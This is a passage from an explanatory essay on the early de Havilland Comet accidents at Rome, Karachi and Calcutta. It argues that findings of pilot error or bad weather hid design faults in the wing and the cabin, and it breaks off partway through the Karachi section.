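# The early Comet accidents blamed on pilots and weather, and how such explanations can hide a design fault

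## The Comet in 1952 and how its accidents were investigated

The de Havilland Comet was a British airliner with four jet engines, and the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service. The state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), put it into service on 2 May 1952. Airlines lost three Comets over the next year. Two were lost during takeoff, at Rome in October 1952 and at Karachi in March 1953, and the third broke up in the air near Calcutta on 2 May 1953. Two more broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, and the British government then withdrew the Comet's permission to fly.

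Investigators at first blamed the pilots for the two take-off accidents, and an Indian court attributed the Calcutta break-up to a storm. Both are local explanations, which attribute a failure to something particular to the event, such as the pilot or the weather. A design fault is a property that every copy of a product shares and that makes failure more likely, whoever operates it. The Comet turned out to have two. Its wing shape left pilots little room for error on take-off, and the metal of its cabin cracked after far fewer flights than its makers expected. The faults were unrelated, so correcting the wing did not make the cabin any safer.

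An accident can have both a local explanation and a design fault, since a pilot may make a real mistake in an aircraft that leaves too small a margin for it. Investigators sometimes get an accident wrong, but even a true or plausible account of one accident can stop people looking for a fault in the aircraft type. The question of when this happens came up again with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and it comes up now when an AI system fails and its maker points to the user or to the way somebody set up a test.

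### The aircraft

De Havilland started designing the Comet in September 1946. The company had built only military aircraft during the war, including jet fighters, and it thought another conventional airliner was a poor bet. BOAC and the Ministry of Supply signed a contract in January 1947 without waiting for a prototype, and the first prototype flew on 27 July 1949. The fullest account of events after design work began is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), which came from a public inquiry into the 1954 accidents under Lord Cohen, a judge.

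Fuel consumption shaped much of the Comet's design. Early jet engines burned three to four times as much fuel at 10,000 feet as at 30,000, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale*, so a jet airliner had to fly high to be profitable. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about double the height of other airliners of the day, and its structure had to be as light as de Havilland could make it.

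People cannot breathe normally at that height, so pumps kept the cabin at a higher pressure than the air outside. When the aircraft was at 40,000 feet, the cabin pressure was equivalent to that at 8,000 feet. The maximum pressure difference between inside and outside was 8.25 lb per square inch, roughly 50 per cent more than in other airliners. This pushed outwards on each square foot of cabin wall with a force of nearly 1,200 lb.

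The four Ghost engines sat inside the wings, close to the body, and gave 5,000 lb of thrust each. Fully loaded, the aircraft could weigh 107,000 lb. Hydraulic units moved the control surfaces, which changed what the pilot could feel through the control column. In an older aircraft, cables or rods connected the column to the hinged surfaces on the tail and wings, and the air pushed back through them, so the column felt heavier in harder manoeuvres. This resistance, called control feel, warns a pilot how hard he is loading the aircraft. With hydraulic controls, the designer has to supply the resistance artificially and decide how strong to make it.

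The first service carried 36 passengers from London to Johannesburg in under 24 hours, cruising at 460 miles per hour, over 100 miles per hour faster than any propeller airliner. BOAC and de Havilland both ran schools for the crews, but nobody had flown a jet airliner commercially before, and experience of the type built up slowly. By July 1953 no Comet had passed 2,500 flying hours. The one lost near Calcutta had flown 1,649, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYV, Saturday 2 May 1953*.

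### Lift, drag and the raising of the nose

A wing holds an aircraft up by pushing air downwards, and the upward force it gets in return is lift. Lift depends mainly on the aircraft's speed and the angle at which the wing meets the air. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so at the same angle a wing gives about one and a half times as much at 100 knots as at 80.

A larger angle also gives more lift, but only up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the air stops following the upper surface of the wing and breaks away in eddies. Lift then falls, and drag, the air's resistance to forward motion, rises steeply. This is called a stall, and it can happen at any speed if the angle is large enough, whether or not the engines are running. The limit depends a good deal on the wing's front edge, called the leading edge, because the air has to turn there to get over the top.

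An aircraft like the Comet starts its take-off run with the nosewheel on the ground and its body nearly level. In this position the wing produces little drag, so the aircraft gathers speed. As it nears flying speed, the pilot pulls back on the column to raise the nose. Fuselage incidence is the nose-up angle of the body during the run. Because the wing is fixed rigidly to the body, each degree of fuselage incidence also increases the wing's angle by one degree.

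Raising the nose a few degrees is enough to lift the aircraft off. If the pilot raises it too far, the wing partly stalls while the wheels are still on the runway or only just clear of it, which is called a ground stall. The aircraft then has too little lift to climb and so much drag that it may not accelerate either. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, but with the end of the runway approaching, most people's instinct is to pull back harder.

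Two features of a jet like the Comet reduced the margin. Its engines' combined thrust was less than a fifth of its maximum weight, which left little to overcome extra drag. Its engines were also buried in the wing, so it lacked the small amount of lift that propellers add at low speed by blowing air back over the wing.

### Gusts, overstressing and fatigue

In steady level flight, lift equals weight. When an aircraft flies into a rising current, the air suddenly meets the wing at a larger angle and the lift jumps, perhaps to double the weight or more in a violent storm. The wing bends upwards and the structure has to carry the extra load. A pilot can produce the same load by pulling hard on the controls. Designers make the structure strong enough for the largest load they expect, plus a margin. Loading it beyond its designed strength is called overstressing, and one such load can break a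 previously sound aircraft.

Fatigue can make metal that supports a large steady load crack and fail under a much smaller one, if the smaller load is applied and removed often enough. The three technical assessors who advised Cohen explained this in a note for the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report. Their main rule was that the closer each load comes to the one that would break the part outright, the fewer repetitions it takes to break it. Steel lasts indefinitely if the load stays below a certain level, but the aluminium alloys from which de Havilland built the Comet generally have no such limit.

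Identical parts also wear out at different times, which engineers call scatter. Cohen's report gives a spread of 9 to 1 or more when the stress is high, so one cabin might survive nine times as many flights as another built from the same drawings. Scatter makes a design fault hard to recognise, because every aircraft has the weakness but they do not all fail together. The first one to break looks like a single unlucky aircraft, and if it was flying in bad weather, investigators can blame the weather.

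By 1952 engineers took fatigue in wings seriously, because turbulence had broken the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly early. Gusts are worst near the ground and in the tropics, and researchers had begun to measure how often they occurred. Engineers worried less about fatigue in cabins, because a pressurised cabin stretches and shrinks only once per flight, far less often than gusts load a wing. De Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which checked its designs, believed that a cabin able to survive double its working pressure would not fail by fatigue in service.

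### Who investigated

Responsibility for investigating an accident abroad fell first to the country where it happened. This rule comes from Article 26 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that also set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an inquiry is required when an accident involves death, serious injury, or a "serious technical defect" in the aircraft or the navigation facilities. If nobody dies or is seriously injured, someone therefore has to judge whether the aircraft was defective before the treaty requires an inquiry that could find out. All 43 people aboard the Comet at Rome survived.

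ICAO adopted its first detailed rules for inquiries, Annex 13 to the Convention, in April 1951. The amendment history in the current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), shows what the rules of 1952 lacked. The country where an aircraft was registered could send observers to an inquiry, but the country that had designed and built it had no such right until an amendment that applied from 1966. In 1962 ICAO's member states had resolved that a country investigating a crash should pass on to the maker's country, as soon as possible, anything that might "reflect on the airworthiness of the aircraft type". The gap made little difference for BOAC's aircraft, since Britain had both built and registered them. It could matter more at Karachi, where the Comet belonged to a Canadian airline.

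Countries could also make their own arrangements. After the first of the 1954 accidents, off the island of Elba, an Italian commission began the investigation and within days agreed to hand it to the Accidents Investigation Branch, the section of the British civil aviation ministry that investigated crashes. The Branch sent inspectors to the site, gathered wreckage and took evidence. It had no large laboratory of its own, so it normally sent wreckage to the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) at Farnborough. The RAE was a government laboratory under a different ministry, the Ministry of Supply, and had specialists in structures and its own test pilots.

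A separate body, the Air Registration Board, had approved the Comet for passengers. It was a company to which the minister had delegated most technical airworthiness work. It wrote the design requirements, examined new types against them and recommended whether the minister should issue a certificate. Airlines, manufacturers and insurers each had four of the eighteen seats on its council. The minister appointed two members, and the council co-opted the other four. About 125 technical staff advised the council. De Havilland, like other approved firms, could itself certify that its work met the requirements.

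Knowledge about the Comet was split among several organisations. A foreign court might hold the evidence on one crash, the Accidents Investigation Branch the evidence on another, and the Board and de Havilland the test results for the design. Each could do its own job properly without anyone comparing the accidents. The RAE compared them in April 1954, after two aircraft had crashed within three months at about the same stage of the climb.

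### What a finding of cause is for

An accident investigation normally ends in a formal finding on the cause, often called the "probable cause" because the evidence may be incomplete. If the crew are dead and the wreckage is burnt or at the bottom of the sea, investigators settle on the account that best fits the remaining evidence.

Under ICAO's rules today, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. But ICAO added a statement of objective to Annex 13 only in the mid-1970s. In the early 1950s, investigations separated cause from blame much less clearly. British law let the minister make regulations under which a pilot could lose his licence as a result of an investigation. The government's lawyers asked Cohen's court what had caused the Elba accident, and their next question was whether the accident was due to the "act or default or negligence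 of any party".

That court also had to consider whether mechanics had maintained this aircraft properly, whether its certificates were valid, its radio in order and its load within limits, and whether the crew had the right licences and enough experience. The last question was what steps would make civil aircraft safer, which the court could answer as broadly as it liked. None of these questions was explicitly about whether other Comets had the same weakness.

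If a pilot raised the nose too high and the aircraft failed to fly, "the pilot raised the nose too high" correctly states what led to the accident. It does not establish how many competent pilots would have done the same in that aircraft, or whether the same pilot would have avoided an accident in another type. Answering those questions requires evidence from outside the accident, such as test flights, reports of near misses and comparisons with other aircraft. Since 2013, ICAO's annex on accident investigation has defined "contributing factors" separately from causes, as things whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. A design fault fits that description well.

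### From May 1952 to February 1955

| Date | Event | Days since the previous accident |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 1952 | First scheduled passenger service | |
| 26 October 1952 | Comet fails to take off at Rome; all 43 aboard survive | |
| 3 March 1953 | Comet crashes on take-off at Karachi; everyone aboard dies | 128 |
| 2 May 1953 | Comet breaks up in a storm near Calcutta; 43 die | 60 |
| 26 May 1953 | Indian court reports on Calcutta | |
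| 10 January 1954 | Comet breaks up near Elba; 35 die | 253 |
| 11 January 1954 | BOAC withdraws its Comets for inspection | |
| 23 March 1954 | Passenger flights resume | |
| 8 April 1954 | Comet breaks up near Naples; 21 die | 88 |
| 12 April 1954 | Government announces withdrawal of the certificate of airworthiness | |
| 19 October 1954 | Cohen inquiry opens its hearings | |
| 1 February 1955 | Cohen inquiry reports | |

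There were 128 days between the Rome and Karachi accidents in which to find the take-off fault before it killed anyone. The 253 days between the Calcutta and Elba accidents count as lost time only if the Calcutta aircraft had a fault that the storm concealed, and no official body has found that it did.

During that second interval, in July 1953, de Havilland also began testing a section of cabin for fatigue, applying the working pressure about 16,000 times. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report, a change in official thinking about cabins in general prompted the test, and new draft requirements were on the way. The section eventually cracked at the corner of a window, but after so many repetitions that the company took the result as proof of an ample safety margin.

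## The Rome take-off accident of October 1952

On the evening of 26 October 1952, BOAC Comet G-ALYZ failed to climb away from Rome's Ciampino airport and ran off the end of the runway. Air Commodore Sir Vernon Brown, the Chief Inspector of Accidents at the British civil aviation ministry, investigated and blamed the captain, Harry Foote. The fullest published account of his report is in the first issue of *Aviation Safety Digest* (1953), a bulletin of accident summaries for pilots from the Australian Department of Civil Aviation.

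### The take-off

G-ALYZ had come from London that afternoon on the service to Johannesburg, and the captain on that leg recorded no defects. Four passengers left at Rome and five joined. The Department of Civil Aviation lists the next stop as Cairo, while Aviation Safety Network lists it as Beirut. Ground staff brought the fuel load to 17,578 kg, nearly four times the weight of the passengers, baggage and freight.

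It was dark and raining when Foote lined up on runway 16. He estimated the visibility at five miles but could see no horizon. He had the flaps at 15 degrees and both windscreen wipers running. At full power, all four engines were turning at 10,250 revolutions per minute, and the crew found the fuel flows, temperatures and pressures correct.

The aircraft accelerated normally at first. At 75 to 80 knots Foote lifted the nosewheel off the runway and corrected a slight swing to the right. At 112 knots he pulled the column back firmly and the aircraft left the ground. When he thought it was high enough, he asked the first officer to raise the undercarriage.

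At about that moment the left wing dropped sharply and the aircraft swung left. The controls responded normally and Foote levelled the wings. He felt that the aircraft was not gaining speed, but he did not check the airspeed indicator. A strong judder began, which he took for the start of a stall. He made two corrective movements of the column, but the judder continued. Before the first officer could raise the undercarriage, the aircraft came down on its main wheels and bounced.

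Foote was now convinced that the engines had lost a good deal of thrust. The end of the runway was close, so he abandoned the take-off. He was still closing the throttles when the undercarriage struck a mound of earth. The aircraft slid about 270 yards over rough ground, losing both main undercarriage legs, and stopped within 10 yards of the boundary fence. A lot of fuel spilled but did not catch fire. One passenger suffered slight shock and another cut a finger.

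Foote was wrong about the engines, but the mistake is easy to understand. A pilot feels acceleration as a push in the back, which depends on the difference between thrust and drag, so too little thrust feels the same as too much drag. But a pilot who has lost thrust near the end of a runway should shut the throttles and try to stop, whereas a pilot in a ground stall should keep full power and lower the nose. Foote could have worked out which problem he had from the engine instruments, if he had had time to read them.

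### Evidence from the crew and the runway

The crew confirmed to investigators that all four engines had given full power throughout. The first officer believed Foote had raised the nosewheel in the usual way, although the column looked "a fair way back". He thought Foote had then lifted the aircraft off by moving the column half-way back from neutral, and had held it there until the left wing dropped. After the bounce, the first officer could not judge how high the nose was because he could see no runway lights.

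Nobody on the ground had a clear view through the dark and the rain. One witness, standing opposite the half-way point of the runway, thought the aircraft's attitude was "critical" as it passed. He kept watching because the nose was exceptionally high, and did not notice the aircraft leave the ground.

The best evidence was on the runway. The Comet had a tail bumper, a small skid under the rear of the body that took the impact if the tail touched the ground. Investigators found bumper marks 3 to 40 feet long along the last 650 yards of the runway. The bumper had lost its shoe, and its bracket was deeply scarred.

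These marks measure the angle without relying on anyone's memory. A sketch in the Department of Civil Aviation's account shows that the bumper touched the runway only when the fuselage incidence reached 11½ degrees. If the main wheels were off the ground, the angle must have been larger still. At 112 knots, an aircraft covers 650 yards in about ten seconds, so Foote's Comet had its nose at least that high more than once in about that time.

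The rest of the wreckage fitted the crew's account. The flaps were at about 15 degrees, matching the cockpit indicator, and the trim settings were neutral. The investigators found that the impact of the overrun had forced the nosewheel up into its housing and let the starboard inner engine swing down through the skin of the wing. They had good grounds for saying that the nose had been much too high and that the engines had been working. Later critics of the report have mostly accepted both points but disputed the conclusions it drew from them.

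### Why the aircraft stopped accelerating

Brown's report contained figures for how the Comet behaved at different angles, some of them from take-off tests by de Havilland.

| Fuselage incidence | Effect or stage of the take-off |
|---|---|
| 2–3° | Normal for the ground run, once the nosewheel is just clear of the runway |
| 6° | Held constant through the run in de Havilland's tests, gave a good take-off distance and climb |
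| 6–6½° | Normal at the moment of lift-off |
| 9° | Wing partly stalled, with high drag, weaker acceleration and a slow shaking of the aircraft |
| 11½° | Tail bumper touches the runway |

The correct lift-off angle was therefore about 3 degrees below an angle known to stall part of the wing. The margin could have been smaller, because the partial stall may have begun somewhere between 6 and 9 degrees. A tail bumper that touched the runway at 8 degrees would have stopped the nose from rising to the angle at which de Havilland had found the wing partly stalled. The Comet's bumper touched at 11½ degrees, so a pilot could be well into the stall with the tail still clear of the ground.

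The pilot also had to move the column back and then partly return it. He pulled it back about 4 inches to raise the nosewheel, then eased it to 1½ inches to hold the nose there. For lift-off he pulled it about 6 inches back from neutral, and again had to return it towards its earlier position, or the nose could go on rising. Like the wing's lift, the force on the tail depends on the square of the speed, so the same column position produces about twice the force at 112 knots as at 80. This fits both the first officer's memory that Foote held the column back and Brown's description of a "progressive" nose-up attitude.

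A simple calculation shows why a few degrees mattered so much. Thrust pushes the aircraft along the runway, while drag and the rolling friction of the wheels hold it back. With T for thrust, D for drag, F for friction, W for weight and g for the acceleration of a falling object:

acceleration = g × (T − D − F) / W

At the maximum weight of 107,000 lb, the engines' combined thrust of 20,000 lb was about 0.19 of the weight. Without drag or friction, the aircraft could have gained only about 3.6 knots each second. If drag and friction together came to 0.19 of the weight, it would not have accelerated at all. A lighter aircraft would have had somewhat more thrust relative to its weight, though this kind of jet engine also loses a little thrust as the aircraft gathers speed.

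Suppose, for illustration, that drag and friction came to 8,000 lb late in a normal run. That would leave 12,000 lb of thrust to accelerate the aircraft, enough to gain about 2.1 knots a second. If the high nose doubled the resistance to 16,000 lb, only 4,000 lb would be left, enough to gain 0.7 knots a second. Gaining another 10 knots would then take 14 seconds instead of about 5 and, at around 110 knots, would use nearly 900 yards of runway instead of about 300.

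Once the wheels leave the ground, drag is the only resistance left. To keep accelerating in level flight at maximum weight, the aircraft needs more than 5.35 times as much lift as drag, the ratio of its weight (107,000 lb) to its thrust (20,000 lb). An unstalled wing achieves this easily, but a partly stalled wing may not. The pilot then cannot gain more lift, because the speed has stopped rising and a larger angle of attack makes the stall worse.

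De Havilland's tests had shown that the aircraft recovered if the pilot pushed the nose "well down". By the same rough calculation, a pilot who did this at the first tail mark would have gained about 20 knots over the remaining 650 yards. So Foote might have saved the take-off, and his two corrective movements were perhaps too small. But he would have had to know that drag was the problem, and then push the nose back down in the dark as the runway ran out.

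### From the 9-degree test to a finding about the captain

People argued publicly about the cause before Brown's report appeared. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Air Commodore Harvey, an MP, complained on 28 January 1953 that a senior BOAC official had said the accident was in no way due to the pilot, and that this had turned out to be wrong. Another MP, Mr Rankin, said that a statement by BOAC's chairman had compelled de Havilland, which built both the aircraft and its engines, to contradict it in the press.

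If the pilot had flown correctly, the engines were the obvious suspect, which is presumably why their maker felt it had to respond. The argument was then over whether the engines of G-ALYZ or its captain, Foote, had failed that night, so proof that the engines were sound counted against him. The third possibility was that the engines worked, the pilot was ordinary, and the Comet was unusually easy to put into a ground stall.

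Brown found that no part of the airframe or engines had failed or malfunctioned. He concluded that the aircraft had not gained speed because its nose kept rising, which caused high drag and a "semi-stalled condition". He gave the probable cause as an "error of judgment by the captain in not appreciating the excessive nose-up attitude".

The conclusion that nothing on G-ALYZ had malfunctioned was correct, but checking for malfunctions cannot reveal a design fault, because an aircraft with such a fault has it even when everything works as designed. Once Brown had ruled out a malfunction, the pilot was the only possible cause left on his list.

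Yet he had evidence about every Comet, because De Havilland's 9-degree result applied to the type, whoever was flying. The Department of Civil Aviation's version of the report puts the result under a heading on take-off techniques, next to the recommended column movements, where it serves as a standard for judging the captain. The same test also supported the conclusion that a Comet could fail to take off if its nose rose about 3 degrees above the correct lift-off angle. That version does not draw this conclusion or make any recommendation about the wing or the cockpit.

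It is less clear how much de Havilland understood at the time. The Department of Civil Aviation gives no date for the tests, so the company may have made them before the accident or in response to it. According to a C&E Museum biography of John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, he was not satisfied after Rome and ran exhaustive take-off tests, which "proved fruitless". This result is hard to reconcile with a report that already contained the 9-degree figure. Perhaps Cunningham could produce the stall on purpose but did not believe that an airline pilot would get into it by accident. The biography does not discuss this, and it describes Foote as "wrongly blamed".

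The ministry published Brown's report on 1 January 1953, 67 days after the accident and 61 days before the take-off accident at Karachi. A finding about the aircraft could have made a difference at Karachi only if it had led to action within those two months.

### Peter Duffey's criticisms

Peter Duffey, a 27-year-old Comet first officer in 1952, belonged to the crew that flew G-ALYZ out from Britain that day. He was not on board for the take-off, but he rode out to the wreck in a police jeep. At 94 he described the accident for *Reprise*, a re-examination of the case in the magazine Flight Safety Australia, and named three technical factors that he said Brown had never discussed. He was recalling events from nearly seventy years earlier and was still indignant on Foote's behalf, but he knew the cockpit, and some of his account can be compared with the report.

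Duffey's first complaint was about the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows a pilot whether the aircraft is level when he cannot see outside. He said that the Comet's had no pitch markings, so a pilot raising the nose could not read off how far he had raised it. The shape of the cockpit windows also hid the natural horizon as the nose came up, although at Rome no horizon was visible anyway.

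If Duffey remembered the instrument correctly, the finding has a serious problem, because Brown blamed Foote for "not appreciating" the angle of the nose when Foote had neither a view nor a scale from which to read it. The first officer's evidence supports this, since he could not tell the aircraft's attitude after the bounce either. Foote could still have looked at his airspeed indicator, and it counts somewhat against him that he did not. But the indicator would only have confirmed that he was not gaining speed, which he already felt, without showing that the angle of the nose was the reason.

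Duffey's second factor was control feel. He said the Comet 1's controls had a spring resistance of only 20 lb at any speed, so the pilot got no feedback from the air. On the later Comet 4, de Havilland fitted artificial feel that grew stiffer as the airspeed rose. Such a system would have made the same column position feel heavier at 112 knots than at 80, and might have prompted Foote to ease off. Of the three factors, this is probably the weakest explanation of the Rome accident. Even a good feel system gives fairly light forces at take-off speeds, and a pilot cannot tell from the resistance whether the nose is at 6 degrees or 9.

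The last factor was the shape of the wing, which Duffey said produced extra drag when the nose was high. His charge against Brown goes a little too far here, because the report did describe a partly stalled wing and its drag, but Brown did not treat this as a fault. De Havilland later accepted that the wing needed changing and fitted a drooped leading edge after the Karachi accident, as Australian Aviation's *Profile* of the Comet records. A flight test surveyor who joined the Air Registration Board in 1955 also listed the ground stall among the Comet's troubles in a recollection published by the C&E Museum.

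Long before the Rome accident, de Havilland had considered how the wing would stall. According to a 2005 history by Graham Simons, quoted in Flight Safety Australia, the prototype had slats, small surfaces along the leading edge that help air follow the wing at large angles. The company fitted them in case one wing dropped suddenly in a stall, as happened to Foote. They made little difference to the stalling speed and were mechanically complicated, so de Havilland removed them early in the flight trials. Simons suggests that they might have prevented the ground stall if they had been set at a larger angle. Judged by stalling speed, the decision was reasonable, but that measure does not show how much drag the wing produces on the runway when the nose is too high.

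Duffey concluded from the wing's behaviour that raising the nose too high by accident was "not a pilot error but a consequence of design". The wing made the result of raising the nose too high much worse, turning what might have been a slow take-off into a failed one, but it did not cause the nose to go too high. If the design also contributed to that, it did so through the instruments, the windows and the controls. Foote could have misjudged the angle, as Brown said, and still have been flying an aircraft whose cockpit made the angle hard to judge and whose wing made small errors dangerous. The issue of the Department of Civil Aviation's bulletin that printed the finding also carried an article arguing that earlier design errors had made many "pilot errors" more probable.

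Duffey also thought Cunningham should have found the problem, since that was a test pilot's job. He said that because of the Rome accident, regulators now require makers of new aircraft to test take-offs with the nose raised too far, to make sure the aircraft can still get off the ground if a pilot makes this mistake.

### The warning in the manual

A good argument for Brown's finding was that BOAC had told its pilots about the danger. In its training manual, BOAC instructed them to raise the nose at 80 knots "until the rumble of the nose wheel ceases", and warned that lifting it further, into an "exaggerated tail-down attitude", would bring "poor acceleration". Foote did roughly what BOAC had warned against, and the aircraft accelerated poorly as a result.

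But the warning was not much use on a dark night. The manual's cue was that the rumble stops when the nosewheel leaves the runway. Foote could tell from this that he had raised the nose enough, but not whether he had raised it too far, because there is no rumble at 3 degrees, at 9 or at 11½. The passage quoted in the report gives no angle in degrees, and "poor acceleration" suggests a longer run rather than an aircraft that will not fly. Foote also had to keep the nose at the right height while the aircraft accelerated from 80 knots to 112, which would take a Comet at maximum weight at least nine seconds even without drag or friction.

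The manual is also evidence against treating the accident as one captain's lapse. BOAC gave the same caution to all its Comet pilots, so somebody at the airline or the maker already knew that the aircraft accelerated badly with its nose high. Under a warning of this kind, each pilot has to deal with the problem himself.

BOAC later changed the technique. Duffey remembered his crew receiving a signal from London at Rangoon with instructions to add 1,000 feet to the take-off distance and keep the nosewheel on the ground until V2, the speed at which an aircraft can climb safely with one engine out. Flight Safety Australia reports this after its account of Karachi. Duffey called the change "a safe solution". If the nose stays down until the aircraft has enough speed to fly, the pilot no longer has to balance it at 2 or 3 degrees by feel, and the nose has far less time to creep upwards.

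John Profumo, the junior minister for civil aviation, defended the finding on other grounds. On 31 May 1954 he told the House of Commons that the Rome accident had been the only one of its kind during the "substantial period" when pilots used the old technique. On this argument, more pilots would have made the same mistake if it had been as easy to make as critics claimed.

This has some merit, since most Comet crews had taken off safely. But the old technique had been in passenger service for less than six months when Foote crashed. Flight Safety Australia describes his take-off as one of the first few hundred of the commercial jet age. One failure in a few hundred would be an alarming rate for an airliner, and one in several thousand would still be bad. Profumo's count also left out anyone who had raised the nose too far but still took off safely because the runway was longer or the aircraft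 lighter. Reports of such near misses would have been better evidence than the number of wrecks.

### What happened to Captain Foote

BOAC took Foote off jets and put him on the Avro York, a four-engined freighter based on the wartime Lancaster bomber. Duffey said that the report sullied Foote's reputation and that his colleagues knew it at the time. He thought Foote was a very good pilot, and recalled a later flight on which a propeller came off a York and damaged the right side of the body, and Foote landed safely on two engines. That landing is evidence against the idea that Foote was an unusually poor pilot who would have got into trouble in any aircraft, though it cannot settle what he did at Rome.

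The British Air Line Pilots Association took up Foote's case. According to Hansard for 31 May 1954, Sir Robert Perkins, an MP, told the Commons that the association considered Foote wrongly blamed. Perkins said that the inquiry had sat in private and that Foote could appeal only to the same court that had convicted him. He added that the Comet's take-off technique had changed three times since the accident, and asked for a full public inquiry.

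Perkins had also asked the government to let Lord Cohen's court consider Rome, Karachi and Calcutta alongside the two accidents of 1954. Profumo refused. He said that Brown had already investigated Rome, that the Indian government had held its own inquiry into Calcutta, and that Britain had no jurisdiction over Pakistan's investigation of Karachi. A wider inquiry would have given Foote a public hearing and put the evidence from Rome and Karachi before one court, though it would not have helped Cohen find the fatigue in the cabin.

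Profumo replied to the complaint about appeals that a different Chief Inspector had reviewed the original investigation. The same office was still checking its own work, however. He said the pilots' association should write to the Treasury Solicitor, the government's lawyer, if it wanted to make representations to Cohen's court.

The association's side won a change in the rules six weeks later. On 14 July, Perkins asked whether the minister would revise the procedure in light of the criticism of the Rome report, and Profumo said yes, according to Hansard. In future, the minister could order a court investigation if the Chief Inspector's preliminary report seemed likely to blame someone heavily enough to seriously damage his career.

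The government made this change out of fairness to individuals, but it could also help to uncover faults in aircraft. A pilot whose career is at stake has a strong reason to look for evidence about the instruments, the controls and the experience of other crews, and a court gives him a chance to present it. In a private investigation, perhaps nobody has the same reason to look. Perkins asked Profumo whether Foote could use the new arrangement. Profumo said he could not, at least not directly, because the change could not be made retrospective. Five days later another MP asked for a full statement on the causes of the Comet crashes, and according to Hansard Profumo had nothing to add about Rome.

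## The Karachi accident of March 1953 and the change to the wing

In the early hours of 3 March 1953, 61 days after the British ministry published its finding against Foote, a second Comet failed to take off. CF-CUN, a new Comet 1A on its way to Canadian Pacific Air Lines, crashed at Karachi, killing all 11 people aboard. It was the first fatal accident to a jet airliner. The nose had again been too high during the takeoff run, but the pilot, the airline and the investigating country were different.

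### The take-off at Karachi

Canadian Pacific had named the aircraft Empress of Hawaii and wanted it in Sydney to open a service to Honolulu on 28 April, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Runway excursion Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1A CF-CUN*. Captain John Pentland and four other crew were flying it out from Britain. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists the six passengers as de Havilland engineers and describes the trip as a demonstration for possible customers, though the delivery flight could also have served that purpose. The aircraft had flown only 51 hours.

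The most detailed early account, in the Australian Department of Civil Aviation's *Aviation Safety Digest No 2* (1953), is based on a press release that followed the Pakistani court of inquiry. There was no wind, visibility was six miles, and bright lights ran along both sides of the runway. Pentland had better conditions than Foote, who had taken off in rain with no visible horizon, but Pentland's aircraft was heavier. It weighed 114,868 lb, which was the maximum for the conditions and the runway and about 7 per cent more than a fully loaded Comet 1.

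A heavier aircraft needs a higher speed to fly and gains speed more slowly for the same thrust, so its take-off run grows roughly with the square of its weight. An aircraft 7 per cent heavier needs about 15 per cent more runway. If the engines at Karachi gave the same 20,000 lb of thrust as those at Rome, the thrust was only 0.17 of the aircraft's weight.

Pentland raised the nosewheel as the aircraft passed 85 knots. According to Aviation Safety Network, he should then have lowered the nose until the wheel was just clear of the runway, but he kept it high. Several people who watched the whole run all agreed that the nose was unusually high for nearly all of it. The tail bumper also left clear marks on the runway. If the Comet 1A sat on its wheels at the same height as Foote's aircraft, the fuselage incidence must have reached 11½ degrees.

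Near the end of the runway, Pentland brought the nose down. The aircraft was just starting to lift when its starboard main wheel hit a culvert outside the perimeter fence. It swerved into a dry canal and struck the 40-foot-high embankment on the far side at more than 138 miles per hour. Fire destroyed the wreckage.

That speed is about 120 knots. Foote had lifted off at 112, and Pentland's heavier aircraft would have needed about 116, so it had probably reached flying speed by the time it hit the culvert. To reach 120 knots in about 8,100 feet, it would have gained an average of 1.5 knots a second. Without drag or friction, it would have gained 3.3. On these rough figures, drag and friction used up more than half the thrust. Peter Duffey, the former Comet first officer who criticised the Rome finding, told Flight Safety Australia that the crew "nearly got away with it".

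The accounts conflict on several details:

- **Airfield.** Aviation Safety Network and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives both give Mauripur, a military airfield. Radschool's *Accident description* (2014) gives Karachi International Airport, and the Australian summary of 1953 also calls the place Karachi Airport. The airfield remains uncertain.
- **Runway length.** The Australian figure is 7,500 feet of paving plus 600 feet of hard rolled sand. The Bureau's figure is 2,500 metres, or 8,200 feet, which is probably the same runway with the sand included.
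- **Wheel.** Duffey remembered the left main wheel hitting a sandbank. The starboard wheel and the culvert are more likely, because they appear in the summary based on the inquiry's press release.
- **Date.** Flight International dated the crash 2 March. At 3.35 in the morning in Karachi, it was still the evening of 2 March in London.

### The Pakistani finding

The court of inquiry concluded that Pentland had lifted the nose too high, "resulting in a partially stalled condition and excessive drag". This stopped the aircraft from accelerating normally and getting airborne within the available distance. The court thought he had realised the nose was too high but corrected it too late.

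It also gave as a contributory cause that Pentland, who had only limited experience of the Comet, had "elected" to take off at night at the maximum weight. In its view, these circumstances required him to follow the prescribed technique strictly, and he had not done so. The Australian summary is slightly more cautious and describes him as "apparently" departing from the technique.

The court had good reason to mention the pilots' experience. The crew had completed a conversion course in Britain, but neither pilot had taken off at night in a Comet or flown one heavily loaded. A pilot who had done both might have noticed the high nose sooner, and noticing it a few seconds sooner would probably have been enough to prevent the accident.

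But a full load and a night departure are normal for an airline. Foote's flight from Rome had also left in the dark with a large fuel load, and BOAC was selling tickets for such flights every week. If taking off in these conditions required "strict adherence" to one technique, any Comet would have had very little margin for error. The court treated this as a demand on the pilot, though it could equally have treated it as a weakness in the aircraft.

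The word "elected" also places much of the responsibility on Pentland. A captain decides whether to take off, but someone else had decided that the crew could finish their training without making a heavy take-off at night. Canadian Pacific cancelled its order for a second Comet 1A and never flew the type in service.

### What Pentland knew about Rome

De Havilland's chief test pilot, John Cunningham, reportedly briefed Pentland on Foote's accident before the flight. This account comes from Graham Simons's history of the Comet, which Flight Safety Australia cites. The book appeared more than fifty years later, and it is not clear how detailed the briefing was. Cunningham might have explained the angles and the recovery, or only warned Pentland in general terms to keep the nose down.

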